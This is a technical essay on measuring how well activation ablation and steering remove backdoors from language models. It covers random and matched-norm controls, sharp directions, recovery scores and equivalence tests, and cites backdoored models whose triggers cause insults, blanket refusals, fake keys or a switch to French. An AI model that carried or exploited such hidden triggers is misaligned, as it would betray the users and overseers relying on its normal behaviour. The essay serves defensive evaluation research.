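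This is still a fairly low bar. The model always chose the most probable next token, so a tiny disturbance that flips one close choice can change everything after it. The estimated direction altered all 100 responses, which suggests that ablating it was the larger disturbance. Although both directions had unit length, ablating them can change the activations by different amounts.

Jalal-Kamali reports p = 0.004 for the first half and a far smaller value for the second. Both p-values compare the ablated model with the untreated one on the same prompts, so they are good evidence that ablating the estimated direction changed the behaviour. They don't test whether ablating a random direction would have done the same. The study used only one random direction per half, so the rank test against random directions cannot give a p-value below 0.5 for either half.

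A control that has little effect in one model may have more in another. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane defined by two directions. When both directions were random, five of the six models tested showed little or no change in how often they refused requests, but the sixth did change. Researchers should therefore run new controls for each model instead of relying on an earlier result.

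Some interventions also need a control for changes introduced by the method itself. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes an English text continue in French. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. To ablate a direction, they leave it out and rebuild the activation from the others. Even with nothing left out, the rebuilt activation differs slightly from the original, and this error alone might stop the backdoor.

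They therefore first rebuild the activation with all its directions, and count an ablation only if the trigger still switches the language at least half the time after rebuilding. They measure the drop in attack success rate (ASR) from the rate after rebuilding instead of the untreated model's rate. By this measure, ablation lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points in the larger of their two models.

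The results also suggest testing whether ablating a backdoor direction suppresses the output better than ablating other directions that detect the trigger. This is a harder test than a comparison with random directions, because the other detectors are also related to the trigger. Many directions in the outputs of attention modules and MLPs were excellent detectors, but ablating them rarely stopped the language switch.

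### Directions that do special damage

An intervention can pass the random-direction control perfectly and still work by damaging the model generally. Passing shows that the effect depends on the direction, which rules out damage that any direction would cause. But some directions harm a model far more than others, and the estimated direction may be one of them.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in a steering vector. They call the 15 most sensitive directions at each tested layer "sharp". Steering vectors made by the difference-of-means method typically had 1 to 5% of their squared length along these directions, while a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional space would have about 15/4,096, or 0.37%. The steering vectors therefore had roughly 3 to 14 times as much of their squared length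 along the most disruptive directions as a random vector of the same length would.

That small share can have a large effect. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp part made up 2.6% of the vector's squared length. With the full vector, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities was about 19 nats, which is very large. Removing the sharp part shortened the vector by little more than 1% but reduced the divergence by a factor of three to four. In a separate test on refusal, steering strongly along the sharp part alone made 70 to 100% of the output incoherent.

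These experiments steered sentiment, flattery, toxicity and refusal, and nobody seems to have repeated them on backdoors. But the method for estimating backdoor vectors is the same. A backdoor direction could beat 19 random directions of equal length at suppressing a fixed string only because it scrambles the text more.

As a partial check, a researcher could use the same method to remove the sharp part from the backdoor direction, then repeat the intervention. If the ASR stays low while the text becomes more coherent, scrambling is probably not the explanation. If the backdoor comes back, the result is ambiguous, because the sharp part might also have carried some of the backdoor signal. Finding the sharp directions takes less than two minutes per layer on a single GPU.

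Elazar and colleagues found a related problem in amnesic probing. As a second control, they gave the deleted labels back to BERT and retrained its final word-prediction step. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97%, so the missing labels could account for the damage. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 74%, so that deletion had clearly removed other useful information too, even though it had narrowly passed the random control.

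Backdoors can have weak points of this kind. Antoun and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the French trigger's signal passes through a single token position, the last in the trigger phrase. Corrupting everything at that position can stop the backdoor, but it can also damage the model's normal abilities. Such an intervention might well beat every random direction.

Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector outperformed the random-head vectors in all six settings, but they measured only the attack success rate (ASR). The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeated the fixed-output experiments and also graded the answers. The ASR on Llama again fell below 5%, but the model recovered fewer than half of its good answers.

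## Matching the size of the control intervention

Ablating a random direction usually changes activations very little, so this control can leave the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged without providing evidence about the backdoor direction. A matched-norm control avoids this by making the random intervention change each activation as much as the real one does.

### How little a random direction removes

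Let h be an activation with n coordinates and length |h|, and let r be a random unit vector. Ablating r removes the component r·h. To find its typical size, rotate the coordinates so that h points along the first axis. A rotation leaves lengths and dot products unchanged, and r is still equally likely to point anywhere, so

r·h = |h| × r₁,

where r₁ is the first coordinate of r. Because r has length one, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square must average 1/n. The root-mean-square size of r₁ is therefore 1/√n, which gives

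typical size of r·h = |h|/√n.

The two 4-billion-parameter models that Kim and colleagues repaired have 2,560-dimensional activations, so ablating a random direction typically removes a component only about 2% (1/√2,560) as long as the activation.

Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 6 along the backdoor direction. Ablating the backdoor direction removes 6, while ablating a random direction removes about 0.2, so the backdoor ablation is about 30 times as large. Trying more random directions one at a time won't help, since about 95% of them would remove less than 0.4. Ablating k random directions together removes k/n of the squared length on average, where n is the dimension of the activation, so it would take about 920 of them to remove as much as the backdoor direction does.

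Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, drew 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, and computed their cosine similarities with a steering vector. The standard deviation was 0.0141, which agrees with the formula's value of 1/√5,120, or 0.0140.

Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so Jalal-Kamali's random ablations would have removed only about 1% of an activation's length at each layer, yet they altered most of the responses.

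### Rules for addition and ablation

Matching is easy for steering. If the real intervention adds a·v, the control adds a·r with the same a, where v and r are unit vectors. If the intervention adds the raw difference of means, the control adds r multiplied by the length of that difference. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early control of this kind. It scaled random vectors to the length of an "anger minus calm" steering vector at each token position, then added them to GPT-2-XL's activations.

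Vectors of equal length are comparable only at the same layer of the same model. A vector of length 5 disturbs an activation of length 10 much more than one of length 100. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length because that length grows with model size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports the same ratio so that readers can compare strengths across layers and models.

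For ablation, the control has to change each activation by the size of the component that the real ablation would remove:

real ablation: h′ = h − (v·h)v

matched control: h′ = h − (v·h)r

The number v·h is the same in both lines, but the control applies it along r. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the component along the backdoor direction was 7 for the triggered activation and 2.2 for the clean mean, so the matched control would also move them by 7 and 2.2.

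Computing the size separately at each token matters for backdoors because the trigger can change it greatly. In the Gemma version of the "You are stupid!" model, Kim and colleagues found that the trigger moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. A control fixed at the average size would disturb triggered inputs too little and clean inputs too much.

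The same idea extends to permanent weight edits. If the real edit replaces a weight matrix W with W − v(vᵀW), the matched control replaces it with W − r(vᵀW). Both edits change the matrix's output by the same amount for any given input. Using W − r(rᵀW) instead would be the weight-editing version of an empty control.

The match is exact only for identical inputs. Kim and colleagues point out that once the two interventions lead the model to write different words, later activations differ, and so do the amounts removed.

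### What equal size leaves unmatched

Two changes of the same size can leave activations of different lengths. For the activation of length 10, ablating its component of 6 leaves a length of √(100 − 36) = 8. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the activation, so when the control adds a change of size 6 along it, the length rises to √(100 + 36) ≈ 11.7. The control removes almost nothing, even though its formula has a minus sign. In effect, it steers the activation, with a strength that varies from token to token.

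The difference in length matters because each layer normalises the activation it reads from the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its length. The ablation therefore strengthens what remains of the activation by 25% at the next layer's input, relative to the untreated model (10/8 = 1.25), while the control weakens the original content by 14% (10/11.7 ≈ 0.86). The two interventions also turn the activation by different angles, about 37 degrees for the ablation and 31 for the control.

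There is some evidence that this favours the real ablation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, shifted activations in a small model by equal distances along several kinds of direction and measured the KL divergence between next-token probabilities before and after. Directions that partly subtracted the original activation changed the output more, on average, than those that did not. Ablation always subtracts part of the original activation. In the example, 3.6 of the 6 units removed lie along the activation. A perpendicular control subtracts none of it, so the ablation could have a larger effect even if the backdoor direction had no special role.

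One remedy is to hold the activation's length fixed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) do this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by rotating the activation towards a direction by a chosen angle. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to rescale the real ablation to preserve length too, and the result would then apply to the rescaled version. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes experiments that change only the length and hold the angle fixed, to test whether length mainly affects the stability of the generated text.

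It is also possible to leave the real ablation alone and tilt the control. Let c be the cosine similarity between v and h, here 0.6, and let s be a random unit vector perpendicular to h. The direction

u = c·h/|h| + √(1 − c²)·s

has the same component of the activation along it as v does. Ablating u removes 6, leaves a length of 8 and turns the activation by 37 degrees, exactly as the real ablation does. The cost is some extra computation, because u has to be recalculated at every token.

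### Size-matched controls inside backdoored models

Kim and colleagues ran size-matched controls on two of their backdoored models, the Gemma and Qwen versions of the "You are stupid!" model. They tested directions for refusal, which their repair is meant to protect, rather than the backdoor direction.

The refusal direction is the difference between mean activations on refused and answered harmful requests. Three further directions capture how that difference varies from one pair of responses to another. The researchers added the refusal direction while the model responded to 128 harmful requests it had previously answered. On 128 requests it had previously refused, they ablated the refusal direction alone, the other three, and all four. Each test had three random controls of equal size, perpendicular to all four directions. The table gives the percentage of responses that a separate classifier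 labelled as refusals.

| Model and intervention | None | Refusal directions | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, add refusal direction | 1.6% | 34.4% | 9.4%, 5.5%, 7.8% |
| Gemma, ablate refusal direction | 95.3% | 48.4% | 72.7%, 85.9%, 92.2% |
| Gemma, ablate other three | 95.3% | 26.6% | 64.1%, 74.2%, 74.2% |
| Gemma, ablate all four | 95.3% | 18.0% | 56.3%, 81.3%, 72.7% |
| Qwen, add refusal direction | 0.8% | 38.3% | 3.9%, 7.8%, 7.0% |
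| Qwen, ablate refusal direction | 96.1% | 69.5% | 86.7%, 82.8%, 85.2% |
| Qwen, ablate other three | 96.1% | 59.4% | 83.6%, 80.5%, 74.2% |
| Qwen, ablate all four | 96.1% | 43.8% | 79.7%, 81.3%, 72.7% |

The estimated directions had a larger effect than every control in every row. This is decent evidence that they matter, though three controls cannot give a p-value below 0.25. But the controls also had sizeable effects. Ablating the refusal direction on Gemma lowered refusals by 47 percentage points, and the controls lowered them by 12 on average. On Qwen the figures were 27 and 11, so a disturbance of the same size in a random direction accounts for about 40% of the fall. An unmatched control that removed about 2% of the activation's length would probably have had almost no effect, and the whole fall would have looked specific to refusal.

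The controls also differ a lot from one another. On Gemma, one random direction lowered refusals to 72.7% and another only to 92.2%. With 128 prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of this gap comes from the directions. A researcher who tested only one control could have concluded that random directions explain nearly half of the effect or almost none.

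### Random directions are not inert

Random directions can change behaviour without doing obvious damage. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added 1,000 random vectors to Llama-3.1-8B, each three-quarters as long as an average activation. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%. The model had refused every harmful request in the test set, but now failed to refuse in about 5% of cases. A good MMLU score therefore does not show that a control left the behaviour of interest unchanged.

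Such effects can exaggerate suppression. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports steering the open model OLMo towards and away from story events labelled "social". At a strength of 16, steering in one random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Steering away from social events lowered it by 17.8 points relative to the random direction, or about 24.4 points relative to no steering. If that random direction was typical, more than a quarter of the 24.4-point drop would have come from steering in any direction.

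### Why equal length is not equal effect

Even a control of exactly the right length may be unfair, because models respond far more strongly to some directions than to others. For a small step of size a along a unit vector v, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

KL ≈ ½a² × vᵀFv,

where KL is the average divergence between the untreated and steered models' next-token probabilities. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly those probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is nine times as large for the backdoor direction as for a random one. At equal lengths, the backdoor direction then changes the output nine times as much, measured by KL divergence. The random direction would have to be three times as long to match it.

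*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of a random perturbation lies in directions that do not affect the output. If that is a share of squared length, the part of a random vector of length 6 that affects the output is only about 1.5 to 2.2 long. A steering vector estimated from the model's own activations may have more of its length in directions that affect the output.

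Small changes to an activation tend to have almost no effect on later layers, but past a certain size the effect rises sharply. Researchers call the flat region an activation plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed activations at an early layer and measured the result near the end of the model. They first tried to set one threshold for all directions, based on how the model responded to random ones, but had to abandon it because the most responsive directions changed the output about 70 times as much as the least responsive. A random control can therefore stay within the plateau even when a real intervention of equal length goes well beyond it.

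Azizi and colleagues found a similar unevenness in their curvature study. Curvature here is the rate at which the effect of a small change accelerates as the change grows. Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the highest curvature they found was between 50 and 3,727 times the lowest. Since the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance, a step along the flattest direction would have to be between 7 and 61 times as long as one along the sharpest to have the same effect. The ratios are rough because they depend on how long the estimation runs. In one case, quadrupling the number of iterations raised the ratio from 766 to 1,488.

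The bias doesn't always favour the real direction. In the GPT-2-XL experiment, the random vectors changed more output tokens than the anger vector of equal length, but did not noticeably change the kind of text the model wrote. A control of equal length can therefore be too weak or too strong, and the only way to tell is to measure its effect on the output.

### Stricter controls

Researchers have tried several alternatives to a random vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. Each rules out a different explanation for why the real direction works.

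| Control | How to build it | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched | Draw two random vectors that vary as real activations do, and subtract one from the other | Any direction in which activations normally vary would work |
| Unrelated prompts | Average the activation differences between randomly paired prompts | Any direction built from differences between real activations would work |
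| Shuffled labels | Swap "triggered" and "clean" at random within the original pairs, then estimate the direction again | The prompts and the estimation method produce the effect by themselves |
| Irrelevant feature | Use a direction with a known but unrelated meaning | Any direction that means something to the model would work |
| Output-matched | Scale a random direction until it changes the output on other prompts as much as the real one does | The real direction simply disturbs the model more |

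The first four still need scaling to the right size, because they choose only where the control points.

Covariance describes how the coordinates of an activation vary together. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a fully random vector does not reflect this. Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched directions changed GPT-2's output more than fully random ones of the same length. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched directions.

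*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports a different result for very small steps. From the third layer onward, the output was significantly more sensitive to differences between real activations than to either kind of random direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that moving towards a real activation disrupted the output sooner than moving towards a random one drawn from the same distribution. However, moving towards another activation also subtracts the original one, and Lee and Heimersheim attribute much of a similar earlier result to that subtraction. Differences between real activations are the safer control because they are at least as demanding as random directions in all of these experiments and hardly more work.

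Covariance matching does not control for sharp directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues found that the 15 directions of greatest variance overlapped with the 15 of greatest curvature about as little as two random sets would. A backdoor direction could therefore outperform covariance-matched controls just because it overlaps more with the sharp directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider differences between unrelated prompts the most stringent of their baselines that carry no meaning. They average these differences over 30 random pairs, as in an ordinary difference of means, except that the pairs share no concept. They also tested whether the model responds differently to individual directions than to mixtures of two. By their fitted formula, activations have to move about 6% further along an even mixture of two meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender, than along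 either one alone to have the same effect. For differences between unrelated prompts, the figure is about 1%, similar to that for fully random directions.

The shuffled-label control keeps the original prompts and the whole estimation procedure, so in principle it is very demanding, but the shuffled direction can end up close to the real one. Luo and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-14B with a vector that steers the model away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. They adjusted every control to match the real vector's KL divergence on neutral prompts. The real vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23.

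| Control (320 of each) | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine similarity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight directions of greatest variance | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

Controls that were more similar to the real direction had effects closer to the real one. All four shuffled vectors that outperformed the real vector had cosine similarities with it above 0.8, so they were largely the same vector. A shuffled control that suppresses the behaviour is therefore weak evidence against the real direction, unless the researcher also reports how similar the two are.

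Luo and colleagues derive a simple prediction for the typical similarity:

A = (root-mean-square component of the pair differences along the real direction) / (root-mean-square length of the pair differences)

A backdoor trigger may shift every prompt's activation in much the same way, which makes shuffled labels a poor control. Suppose each triggered activation differs from its clean partner by 5 along the backdoor direction and by 3 in unrelated directions. Then A = 5/√(25 + 9) ≈ 0.86. Shuffling the labels flips the sign of some differences, but they still lie mostly along the same line. Scaling the result up to full length therefore restores most of the backdoor direction or its exact opposite. The sign doesn't matter for ablation, so the control would remove much of the backdoor direction. Using more prompts would not help, because A does not shrink as the number of pairs grows. For a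 strong, consistent trigger, differences between unrelated clean prompts make a better control.

**Irrelevant features.** Sparse autoencoders provide directions with recognisable meanings, such as a topic or a language, but these directions do not necessarily have specific effects. Lee and Heimersheim found that they always changed GPT-2's output more than fully random directions, but not always more than covariance-matched ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that unrelated features affected refusal in Llama-3.1-8B about as much as random directions did.

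Backdoor researchers could build a closer comparison by inserting a harmless nonsense word into the same prompts in place of the trigger, computing the difference of means, and ablating the resulting direction on triggered inputs. If that also stopped the attacker's output, ablating the trigger direction might work by removing the model's response to any odd word in the prompt.

**Output-matched controls.** Matching on output change is the most direct way to handle unequal sensitivity, because it compares directions that change the model's output by similar amounts. Raj compared three kinds of control for steering vectors aimed at seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models. For each of 109 combinations of vector and strength, Raj drew 20 controls of each kind. The output-matched controls had to come within 10% of the real vector's KL divergence on 48 prompts about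 the other six behaviours. The search succeeded for 95% of these controls overall, but for only 82% on Mistral.

The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three kinds of control had averages near zero. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls in 105 of the 109 cases, that of the output-matched controls in 92, and that of the shuffled controls in 79. Most vectors passed each comparison, but the equal-length control made them look somewhat more specific than the stricter controls did.

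Random directions could still lower the ASR in a backdoor experiment, despite the near-zero averages. Raj measured a probability that could move either way, so random increases and decreases cancelled out. An ASR that starts at 100% can only fall, so every random direction that disturbs the attacker's output lowers it, with no increases to offset the drop.

Output matching is also harder to apply to backdoors. On triggered inputs, a successful intervention changes the output a lot, because it replaces the attacker's output with a normal answer. A random direction scaled up to change those outputs equally would also have to displace the attacker's output, which would lower the ASR almost by construction. The matching therefore has to use clean inputs. This works reasonably well for steering, which moves clean and triggered activations by the same distance. It works badly for an ablation that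 hardly affects clean inputs, because the matched random direction would be very weak and the control would again do almost nothing. For ablation, a better starting point is a control that matches the size of the activation change at every token, preferably along differences between unrelated prompts.

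## Capability on triggered inputs

An intervention can beat every matched control and still leave a model that answers badly when the trigger is present. Researchers often check for damage by running standard benchmarks without the trigger. This tests the model only on inputs where it already behaved normally, so it doesn't show whether the intervention repaired the answers to triggered prompts.

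The intervention may also change the model's behavior far more on triggered inputs than on clean ones. Kim and colleagues designed their backdoor direction so that ablating it leaves the average clean activation unchanged, but the trigger moves activations far along that direction. A benchmark without the trigger therefore tests the model where the edit has the least effect. In the Gemma version of their "You are stupid!" model, the edit shifted next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token on clean prompts and 4.47 on triggered ones, about 90 times as much.

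The figure for triggered inputs is measured on the backdoored model's own responses, which for this backdoor are mostly the insult. A large value means the edited model no longer gives the insult a high probability. It doesn't show whether the model now writes a correct answer or nonsense. The seven capability benchmarks don't show this either, because they don't include the trigger.

### Four measurements on the same questions

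A better design is to ask the model the same questions with and without the trigger, both with and without the intervention. In this invented example, each cell shows the share of correct answers.

| | No intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 80% | 78% |
| Trigger | 4% | 61% |

The trigger lowers the untreated model's accuracy by 76 points (left column). The intervention lowers accuracy on clean questions by 2 points (top row), so a researcher who measured only clean questions could truthfully report that the model kept 97.5% of its accuracy. But the treated model scores only 61% with the trigger. That is 19 points short of triggered-input parity, which means scoring as well with the trigger as the untreated model does without it.

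In the right column, the treated model scores 61% with the trigger and 78% without it, so most of the shortfall is confined to triggered inputs. If it had scored 61% in both rows, the intervention would have harmed it everywhere and the trigger would no longer affect its accuracy. The gap means that either the backdoor still controls some answers or the intervention does extra damage when the trigger is present. To find out which, the researcher has to read and sort the wrong answers, as in the earlier comparison of interventions A and B.

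Tests of capability on triggered inputs should require the model to write out its answers. Benchmarks such as HellaSwag (common sense) and ARC-Challenge (science) only compare the probabilities that the model assigns to a few given answers. A backdoor that makes the model write an insult may barely affect how it ranks those answers, and the ranking can also stay accurate when the model is seriously damaged. On Kim and colleagues' Gemma model with the fake-key backdoor, the CROW defence nearly halved the instruction-following score, as described earlier, but the HellaSwag score rose from 72.0% to 72.9% and the ARC-Challenge score from 52.4% to 54.6%.

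The researcher should also confirm that the backdoor activates on the chosen questions. The fake-key backdoor activates only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a coding request. Triggered maths problems should therefore not activate it, so a perfect score on them would not be evidence of a repair.

The same mismatch can undermine a defence. Kim and colleagues tested one that fine-tunes the model on 100 triggered prompts paired with normal answers. It reduced the ASR to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors but left it between 84% and 91.5% for the fake-key backdoor, probably because the 100 prompts came from a general instruction dataset and few of them asked for code.

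Any stray word in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, even if the model has no backdoor. To allow for this, the researcher can replace the trigger with a harmless nonsense word and run the untreated model again. If its accuracy drops from 80% to 79%, 79% is the fair target for the treated model.

### The recovery score

A single number can summarise how much of the lost accuracy the intervention restored:

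recovery = (treated triggered − untreated triggered) / (untreated clean − untreated triggered)

In the example, the score is (61 − 4)/(80 − 4) = 57/76 = 0.75, so the intervention restored three quarters of the accuracy the trigger had removed. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means no improvement. A model that wrote only gibberish would get (0 − 4)/76, or about −0.05, no matter how low its ASR was.

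The recovery score is unreliable when the trigger lowers accuracy only slightly, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose the untreated model scores 80% without the trigger and 77% with it. If the treated model scores 78% with the trigger, recovery is 0.33, and if it scores 79%, recovery is 0.67. With 200 questions, two more correct answers are enough to double recovery in this way.

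A treatment that improves the model overall can also hide a remaining effect of the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples raised the average benchmark score of Kim and colleagues' Qwen insult model from 64.2% to 66.6%. After such a gain, a model could match its old clean score on triggered questions even if the trigger still lowered its score by two points. Researchers should therefore publish all four cells along with the recovery score.

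### Robust accuracy in image classifiers

Accuracy on triggered inputs is a standard measure in research on image classifiers, where work on backdoors began earlier than it did for language models. The benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) includes it in its regular metrics as "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that a model assigns to their original class. For language models, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls the same measure "poisoned accuracy".

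According to *BackdoorBench*, defenders should aim to raise robust accuracy by as much as they lower the ASR. With two classes this happens automatically, because a triggered image that no longer gets the attacker's label can only get the correct one. With 200 classes, it could get any of 198 other wrong labels, and the benchmark's results suggest that recovering the correct label is very hard when there are many classes. Language models are even harder because they have no fixed list of outputs.

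*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all four cells. Vision transformers are image classifiers with much the same architecture as language models. The researchers computed a direction as the difference of means between triggered and clean images, then removed it from the weights of 33 backdoored models. The table gives their average results, in per cent, and recovery scores calculated from those averages.

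| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 |
| Clean accuracy after | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 |
| Triggered accuracy before | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Triggered accuracy after | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| ASR after | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Recovery score | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

On TinyImageNet, the treated models are 14 points less accurate on triggered images than the untreated models are on clean ones, although the repair would look almost perfect from ASR and clean accuracy alone. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor partly survived in models with one type of trigger, which explains some of the low recovery there.

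Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger, which distorts the image and can make it harder to recognise, but they don't measure how much. Showing the same triggered images to a classifier without a backdoor would measure this effect. It would be a similar control to using a nonsense word in a text prompt.

They also tried steering, and judged it by triggered accuracy instead of the ASR. Subtracting the direction from all tokens at one layer raised triggered accuracy from 2% to 54% on average, compared with 65% for the weight edit. They caution that subtraction in later layers might stop the model from predicting the attacker's class at all. As with trigger shifting, the remedy is to include triggered images that really belong to that class. For a refusal backdoor, the equivalent is to include triggered requests that the model should refuse.

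### Why parity needs an equivalence test

A significance test on a small set of questions can miss a large loss, but researchers sometimes claim parity because such a test found no difference. Suppose the untreated model answers 40 of 50 questions correctly without the trigger, and the treated model answers 35 correctly with it. Nine questions went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, gives p = 0.27, which is not significant. The observed loss is 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 4.

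*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discusses the same mistake in claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. It recommends an equivalence test of whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). For a margin of 5 points, the researcher uses one test to try to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and the other to try to rule out a gain of that size, and claims equivalence only if both are ruled out.

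For paired questions, let b be the share that only the untreated model answered correctly, without the trigger, and c the share that only the treated model answered correctly, with it. The difference in accuracy is d = c − b, and with n questions its standard error is approximately

SE = √((b + c − d²)/n).

With each test at the 5% level, the model passes if the whole interval d ± 1.645 × SE lies between −5 and +5 points. A researcher who cares only about losses can ignore the upper limit.

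The number of questions needed depends on b + c, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. If the true accuracies are equal, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × (b + c)/m²

questions, where m is the margin as a fraction. For b + c = 0.2 and m = 0.05, this gives about 690. If the treated model is really 2 points worse, it is still within the margin, but showing this takes about twice as many questions.

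| Questions on which exactly one is right | Needed if accuracies are equal | Needed if the treated model is 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 | 680 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,370 |
| 30% | 1,030 | 2,060 |

Backdoor experiments are often smaller than this. Kim and colleagues used 200 triggered prompts. If exactly one of the two models answered correctly on 20% of those prompts, a parity test would have an interval of 5.2 points either side of the observed difference. The test could not establish parity within 5 points even if both models had the same number of correct answers.

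Using the same questions in both conditions greatly reduces the number needed. At 80% accuracy, comparing two separate sets would require about 1,100 questions in each.

A published test outside backdoor research suggests that the estimate of 690 is about right. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired items and a preset margin of 5 points, which was enough to show that one cheaper set-up was equivalent to a stronger model. Another comparison showed equivalence only with a margin of 7 points, and a third only with 12.

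Two models can also be equivalent by this standard and still show a statistically significant difference. *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 paired items per model. It found significant differences for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin. A small but real loss like this may be acceptable in a backdoor repair.

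Researchers need to choose the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise they can pick one that the model passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use software tools, tested a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper rightly treats this as exploratory. In the earlier example with accuracies of 80% and 4%, a margin of 5 points would require a treated accuracy of at least 75%, or a recovery score of 0.93.

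### Good answers after subtracting the backdoor vector

Real backdoor results can look much worse by this standard. Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector lowered the attack success rate clearly more than its random baseline did. In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the experiment for the fixed-output backdoor, which makes the model refuse every triggered request, and graded the answers.

The researcher used Yu and colleagues' code and the same two base models, but tested the models on 256 prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data, whereas the original evaluation had reused fine-tuning prompts. The backdoor was somewhat weaker on the new prompts. For example, after the researcher switched off 32 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR was 81% on fine-tuning prompts and 74% on new ones.

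Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, graded each response:

- **Good:** an appropriate and accurate answer.
- **Strange:** an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or minor typos.
- **Wrong:** an answer that contains something false, misses the question or breaks an instruction.
- **Refused:** a refusal or an excuse for not answering.

The judge saw all the responses to a prompt together, so that similar answers would get the same grade.

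To check the judge, the researcher graded 280 responses by hand and disagreed with it on 24. After reading the judge's reasoning, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong in 13 of these cases and the hand grade was wrong in 11. This puts the judge's accuracy at 95.4%, which may be too high because the check would miss any mistakes that both made. Still, the judge's errors are unlikely to have distorted the main result much. Even if the judge were wrong in every disagreement, a 9% error rate would affect about 22 of 256 responses, while the shortfall in good answers was 90 on Llama and 136 on Qwen.

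The researcher then defined a behavioural attack success rate, which compares good answers after the intervention with good answers when the trigger is absent:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger, after the intervention) / (share of good answers without the trigger, before it)

If a model replaced half of its good answers with refusals in new words, the ordinary ASR would be zero and the behavioural ASR would be 50%. The table gives the results for the backdoor vector at the best layer for each measure.

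| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers without the trigger, before | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers with the trigger, after | 30.47% | 20.70% |
| Behavioural ASR before | 100% | 99.5% |
| Behavioural ASR after | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in behavioural ASR | 46% | 28% |
| Reduction in ordinary ASR | 95% | 75% |

These reductions are almost the same as the recovery scores. On Llama, the untreated model gave no good answers to triggered prompts, so the recovery score is 30.47/65.63, or 0.46. On Qwen, the score is 0.28.

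Many of the supposed successes on Llama were near-copies of the attacker's refusal. The ordinary ASR was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the responses there were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." The scoring rule missed them because it matched sentences beginning "I am sorry". The backdoor had therefore mostly survived in different words, and general damage explains at most a minority of the fall in ASR.

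Choosing the layer by ordinary ASR would have led to layer 20, where the repair reduced ASR by 95% but restored only about 5% of the good answers lost to the trigger. Layer 11 gave the most good answers, about ten times as many as layer 20, and fewer than half as many refusals. This implies that only about 3% of answers at layer 20 were good.

Switching off attention heads worked even less well on Llama. With 32 heads off, the method appeared to suppress the backdoor about 30% of the time when measured by the ordinary ASR, but only 1% of the time when every kind of refusal was counted. Of the 256 responses, 58 contained some version of "We are sorry". On Qwen, switching off more heads produced more good answers but also more wrong ones, and made answers to clean prompts worse.

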